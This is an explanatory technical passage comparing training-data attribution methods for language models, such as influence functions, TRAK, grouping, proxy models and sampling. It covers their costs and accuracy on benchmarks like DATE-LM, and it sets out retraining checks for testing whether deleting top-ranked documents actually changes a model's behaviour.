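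Most of the computation in gradient methods goes into the training examples' gradients, so a developer can save a lot of it by computing fewer gradients. *FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) used a nearest-neighbour search to pick candidates and computed influence scores only for those. For a text classifier with 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 training examples, scoring every example took more than two hours per query, while scoring the 1,000 nearest neighbours took about a minute and a half.

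The paper reports an 80-fold speed-up, but the faster version also used four graphics processors instead of one. On a single processor, the speed-up was 38-fold. Better settings for LiSSA accounted for part of this speed-up by cutting the time for the inverse-Hessian step by more than half.

The filter also misses many influential examples. The 50,000 nearest neighbours contained almost 60% of the examples with the largest influence scores, and the 5,000 nearest contained about 20%, compared with about 13% and 1% expected from random samples of the same sizes. The 80-fold speed-up used only 1,000 neighbours, so it probably missed more than four-fifths of the top examples. The missed examples are those that don't resemble the query, which a similarity search alone would also miss. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a random sample to the candidates. If many of the random documents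 score as high as the neighbours, the filter is discarding too much.

Scoring examples in groups saves time because each group needs only one gradient. A group's influence estimate is the sum of its members' estimates, so Ley and colleagues compute the gradient of the group's summed loss. A graphics processor takes about as long to process a batch of small examples as a single one, until the batch fills the processor. Ley and colleagues report speed-ups of 10 to 50 times.

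Larger groups stop helping once they exceed that limit. In a test on QNLI, a set of question and sentence pairs, Ley and colleagues used influence functions to find wrong labels, where 0.5 is chance:

| Examples per group | Accuracy at finding wrong labels | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 2,207 s |
| 4 | 0.695 | 493 s |
| 16 | 0.684 | 187 s |
| 64 | 0.605 | 145 s |
| 256 | 0.508 | 135 s |

Going from groups of 16 to groups of 256 saved 52 seconds but lost nearly all the accuracy. The best group size varies. For example, TracIn on CIFAR-10 was as accurate with groups of 256 as with single examples. The speed-up from grouping may be much smaller for a large language model, because one long document can already use the processor's full capacity. The speed-up was also less than twofold for LiSSA on CIFAR-10, where solving for the inverse Hessian took most of the time.

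The way the developer forms the groups also matters. A group of two examples with scores of +5 and −5 scores zero, which hides both examples. When handwritten digits were grouped randomly in sets of 64, about half the members of the top-scoring group had negative individual scores. Clustering the digits by the gradients of their losses with respect to the activations of the layer just before the classifier gave a top group with only positive scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that summed influence estimates tend to understate a group's influence but often rank groups well, so they are better for choosing which source to delete than for predicting how much the deletion will change.

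A third shortcut is to study a smaller model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and checked whether data that lowered a small model's loss also lowered a large one's. The large model had 760 million parameters. A proxy with 57 million parameters took 175 times less computation to train, and its losses closely predicted the large model's on four of six test sets (*R*² of 0.97 or more). On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, *R*² was only 0.65. The smallest proxy, which took 370 times less computation, also did poorly on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions.

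These comparisons involved very different datasets, such as scientific papers and books, so they don't show that small and large models respond similarly to individual documents. For evidence about individual examples, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict how retraining would affect the largest one. On ImageNet, the large model's own scores had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from proxies 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19. The drop was small, but there was little accuracy to lose. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that a better attribution method might depend more on the size of the proxy.

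A proxy model can be useful even if it can't do the task. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, small models scored at chance, but their losses still followed the large model's. The developer investigating the wrong cutoff date could therefore track that date's log-probability in a small model, even if the small model never gives it as an answer. This may be less reliable than the HellaSwag result suggests, because the cutoff date is a fact, and the result on TriviaQA, which tests facts, was poor.

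Sampling the corpus is the simplest shortcut, but it can miss rare causes completely. If 20 documents state the false date and the developer samples 0.45% of the corpus at random, the sample has only a 9% chance of containing any of them. Sampling is much safer for questions about broad types of data, each with millions of documents.

The errors also compound. If a developer takes a 10% sample and applies a filter that keeps 60% of the influential documents in it, only about 6% of all the influential documents remain.

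### 576 groups of pre-training documents

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, combined sampling with grouping to look for the parts of a pre-training corpus that support different skills in OLMo 3 7B. They sampled 5.68 million of the corpus's about 1.26 billion distinct documents. They considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents by 24 topics and 24 formats and averaged the TrackStar scores in each of the 576 combinations, or bins.

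Most bins contained 10,000 documents. Averaging that many scores makes independent noise 100 times smaller, but it doesn't reduce errors shared by all the documents in a bin. For instance, if gradient similarity is higher for texts in the same format as the query, a question-and-answer query will inflate the score of every question-and-answer page.

Matlin and colleagues used four benchmarks as queries: SocialIQA (everyday social situations), ARC-Challenge (scientific reasoning), and the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU (broad knowledge). Technical documentation scored highest for all of them except SocialIQA, for which customer support pages, literature and social life scored higher. SocialIQA's top bin was literature in a customer-support format, 16 standard deviations above the average bin. Few pages fit both labels well, so this result may partly reflect mistakes by the classifiers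 that sorted the documents.

The researchers could not retrain the model, so they used unlearning, which trains a finished model further to make it forget selected documents. For each topic, they made the model forget either the documents with the highest scores for a benchmark or random documents from the same topic, and compared the drops in accuracy. For SocialIQA, accuracy fell clearly more when the model forgot the high-scoring documents (*p* ≈ 10⁻⁵). For MMLU's STEM questions the evidence was weak, since the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. The social-science questions showed no significant difference, and for ARC-Challenge accuracy fell slightly more when the model forgot the random documents.

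Matlin and colleagues call this partial validation, which is fair, but it mostly supports a different claim from their main one. Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so the comparison tests whether document scores are accurate within a topic, not whether the highest-scoring bins matter more than the others. They could test this by making the model forget equal numbers of random documents from high-scoring and low-scoring bins. Another limitation is that making a model forget a document is different from never training it on that document.

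### Results on common tasks

Published comparisons don't agree on a best method. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on three practical tasks, including selecting fine-tuning data that improves a model on a given benchmark and finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version of the unsafe-example task added examples in which the assistant safely refuses a harmful request.

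The last task was to find the training examples behind facts the model had learned. Names in the training data were replaced, for example Microsoft with Google, so that a search for shared words would no longer have an unfair advantage.

These results are for Llama models with eight billion parameters. The scores for unsafe examples are the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would score about 0.01 or less. The last column gives the share of relevant examples that appear in the top 50.

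| Method | MMLU accuracy after data selection | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, refusals added | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 60.2% | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 59.5% | – | – | 0.313 |
| Similarity of activations | 61.2% | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | – | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4% | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 60.0% | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
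| WildGuard, a safety classifier | – | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |

Activation similarity did at least as well as the gradient methods on every task here, apart from a negligible difference on altered facts, and used about half as much computation to select data. Its relative accuracy depends partly on the model. On Pythia-1B, a smaller language model, gradient cosine found 49% of the altered facts in its top 50, compared with 38% for activation similarity.

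Every method except the safety classifiers wrongly ranked the refusals highly. A refusal contains the same harmful request as an unsafe example, so it looks similar and has a similar gradient. Deleting the top-ranked examples would therefore also delete much of the data that made the model safer. If a classifier can recognise the unwanted behaviour in the text, it is probably the better tool.

Software can also limit the choice of method. Jiao and colleagues left EK-FAC out of their tests at eight billion parameters because it didn't scale to that size in their setup, although Grosse and colleagues had already used it on a model with 52 billion.

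In the *dattri* benchmark, Deng and colleagues found that influence functions with conjugate gradient or LiSSA worked very well for logistic regression on all three of their tests. On neural networks, TRAK was the only method they rated much better than random on the LDS, and they gave it the same rating for finding mislabelled data. But Ley and colleagues also used TRAK to find mislabelled data, with ten models per dataset, and it did no better than chance on any of their four datasets. They suggest that ten models may have been too few. Both results may be correct, but a method's rank in one benchmark is weak evidence that it will work in a different setup.

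### Three budgets

The developer with one wrong cutoff date has enough compute to repeat the fine-tuning a few times, and so can use MAGIC, which needs the equivalent of three to five training runs. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor for a query. Measuring the LDS as in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* would take 300 more runs, or 60 to 100 times as much computation as the scores, which is hard to justify for a single query.

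If a text search finds 20 fine-tuning documents with the wrong date, the developer can remove all 20 and retrain once. This takes less computation than a replay and directly measures the effect of removing the group. If the retrained model no longer gives the wrong date, the developer has a fix, though one run doesn't show that it would work with other seeds. Attribution becomes worthwhile if the model still gives the wrong date or the search finds no obvious candidates.

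With 500 queries, separate replays would take 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. SPELL could use 100 combined replays instead, which would take 300 to 500 runs plus 100 forward passes through training. However, SPELL was much less accurate with that budget, with an LDS only about half that of separate replays. All 500 queries can share the same 300 retrained models, so a full accuracy check now takes less than one run per query.

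The developer should consider measuring the influence of groups of documents before running either. If the fine-tuning data come from 50 sources, 50 new runs are enough to leave out each source in turn, and the developer can use the resulting models to measure each source's effect on all 500 queries. This takes a fraction of the computation of 100 combined replays and has no approximation error for that seed. It can't identify individual documents within a source, but the developer could then run replays or influence functions on the most important source alone.

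For a pre-training corpus, the comparison is between a text search, which needs no gradients, and an index of compressed gradients, which needs one for every document. The study by Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 H200-equivalent GPU-hours but scored only 0.45% of the documents.

Covering the whole corpus would take far fewer than the 8.2 million GPU-hours that dividing 37,000 by 0.45% gives. The 37,000 hours also include sorting about 1.26 billion documents by topic and format, scoring six benchmarks and running all the unlearning experiments. Most of that work would not grow with the number of documents in the gradient index.

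The LoRIF timings for the same model give a better estimate. One H200 took 68 hours to process 2.2 million examples of at most 1,024 tokens, which is no more than 33 million tokens an hour. The documents sampled by Matlin and colleagues average about 1,850 tokens. If the whole corpus has the same average, it contains 2.3 trillion tokens, and computing all the gradients would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $210,000. The smaller LoRIF index would fill about 50 terabytes if each document took up as much space as in the test, and more if long documents had to be split.

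For a handful of queries, a text search followed by gradient scores for a few million candidates is much more realistic than the full index. It can still miss causes that don't resemble the query, so failing to find a cause would not show that the corpus has none. The full index makes sense for an organisation that expects to ask thousands of questions about the same model.

### A retraining check with about 20 runs

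A developer who plans to delete the top-ranked documents can test that decision without measuring the LDS. For one specific model with a fixed seed and data order, the test could go like this:

1. Decide how many documents to remove, say 200, before looking at any results.
2. Repeat the original run with all the data and confirm that it gives the same model.
3. Set the weights of the 200 top-ranked documents to zero and train again.
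4. Do the same for the 200 documents that BM25 or an embedding search ranks highest.
5. Do the same for 19 random sets of 200 documents, and compare how much each removal changes the query.

If the ranking were useless, the top-ranked set would have only a 5% chance of beating all 19 random sets. The random sets should come from the same sources as the top-ranked set and have about the same total length, because removing more text can have a larger effect by itself. The similarity baseline shows whether the attribution method improved on a simple search. The check takes 22 runs, or about 25 to 27 including the replay.

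The developer should also measure the model's performance on a few unrelated queries. If removing the documents lowers performance on these too, the documents may be good training data in general, with no special connection to the cutoff date.

If the question is about the average model, the developer should use the runs to train with different seeds. Training with five seeds on the full data and five after each type of removal (top-ranked, similarity and random) takes 20 runs. The difference between two averages of five then has a standard error of about 0.63 times the standard deviation between seeds. If the log-probability of the wrong date has a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds, the test can't reliably detect differences below about 0.4. A smaller effect may be real, but the developer would need more seeds to detect it.

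Some problems can be detected before any retraining, such as the same documents topping the lists for unrelated queries. Two random lists of 100 documents drawn from 1.7 million would share 0.006 documents on average, so even five shared documents need an explanation. The shared documents may have unusually large gradients, in which case using cosine similarity should reduce the overlap. Broadly useful documents can also rank highly for many queries, but they don't explain any particular one.

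Another is that the ranking changes when the developer makes the damping ten times larger or smaller, or uses a different random projection. The model is the same in each case, so the disagreement comes from the method. Rankings can also differ between models trained with different seeds. This may reflect a real difference between the models, and *MathaMAGICal* lists variation between runs as one reason attribution scores can disagree with retraining. Either way, the developer can't count on a deletion based on one ranking to work in a new run.

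The clearest warning is that removing the top-ranked documents has no more effect than removing random ones. A 2026 post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this on behaviours that a model had acquired during fine-tuning. For each behaviour, the researchers removed the documents that attribution methods ranked highest and retrained the model. This was generally no more effective than random removal, whichever method they used.

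The filtering did seem to work in a control experiment, where narrow fine-tuning on a known set of bad data had made a model misbehave more broadly. A simple error in the attribution code is therefore less likely to have caused the other failures. Many of the behaviours also reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned on only coding examples or only reasoning examples. Their best guess is that fine-tuning brings out these behaviours without the model learning them from any small set of documents.

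If removing documents doesn't fix the problem, a developer can run similar tests. The developer can first add 20 documents containing an invented fact, then check whether the method finds them and whether removing them makes the model forget the fact. If both happen, the method works in that setup, and the developer can fine-tune on separate parts of the data to see how widely the cause is spread. If the model gives the wrong cutoff date whichever part it is trained on, deleting a few hundred documents won't remove the error, and adding examples with the right date is probably a better repair.
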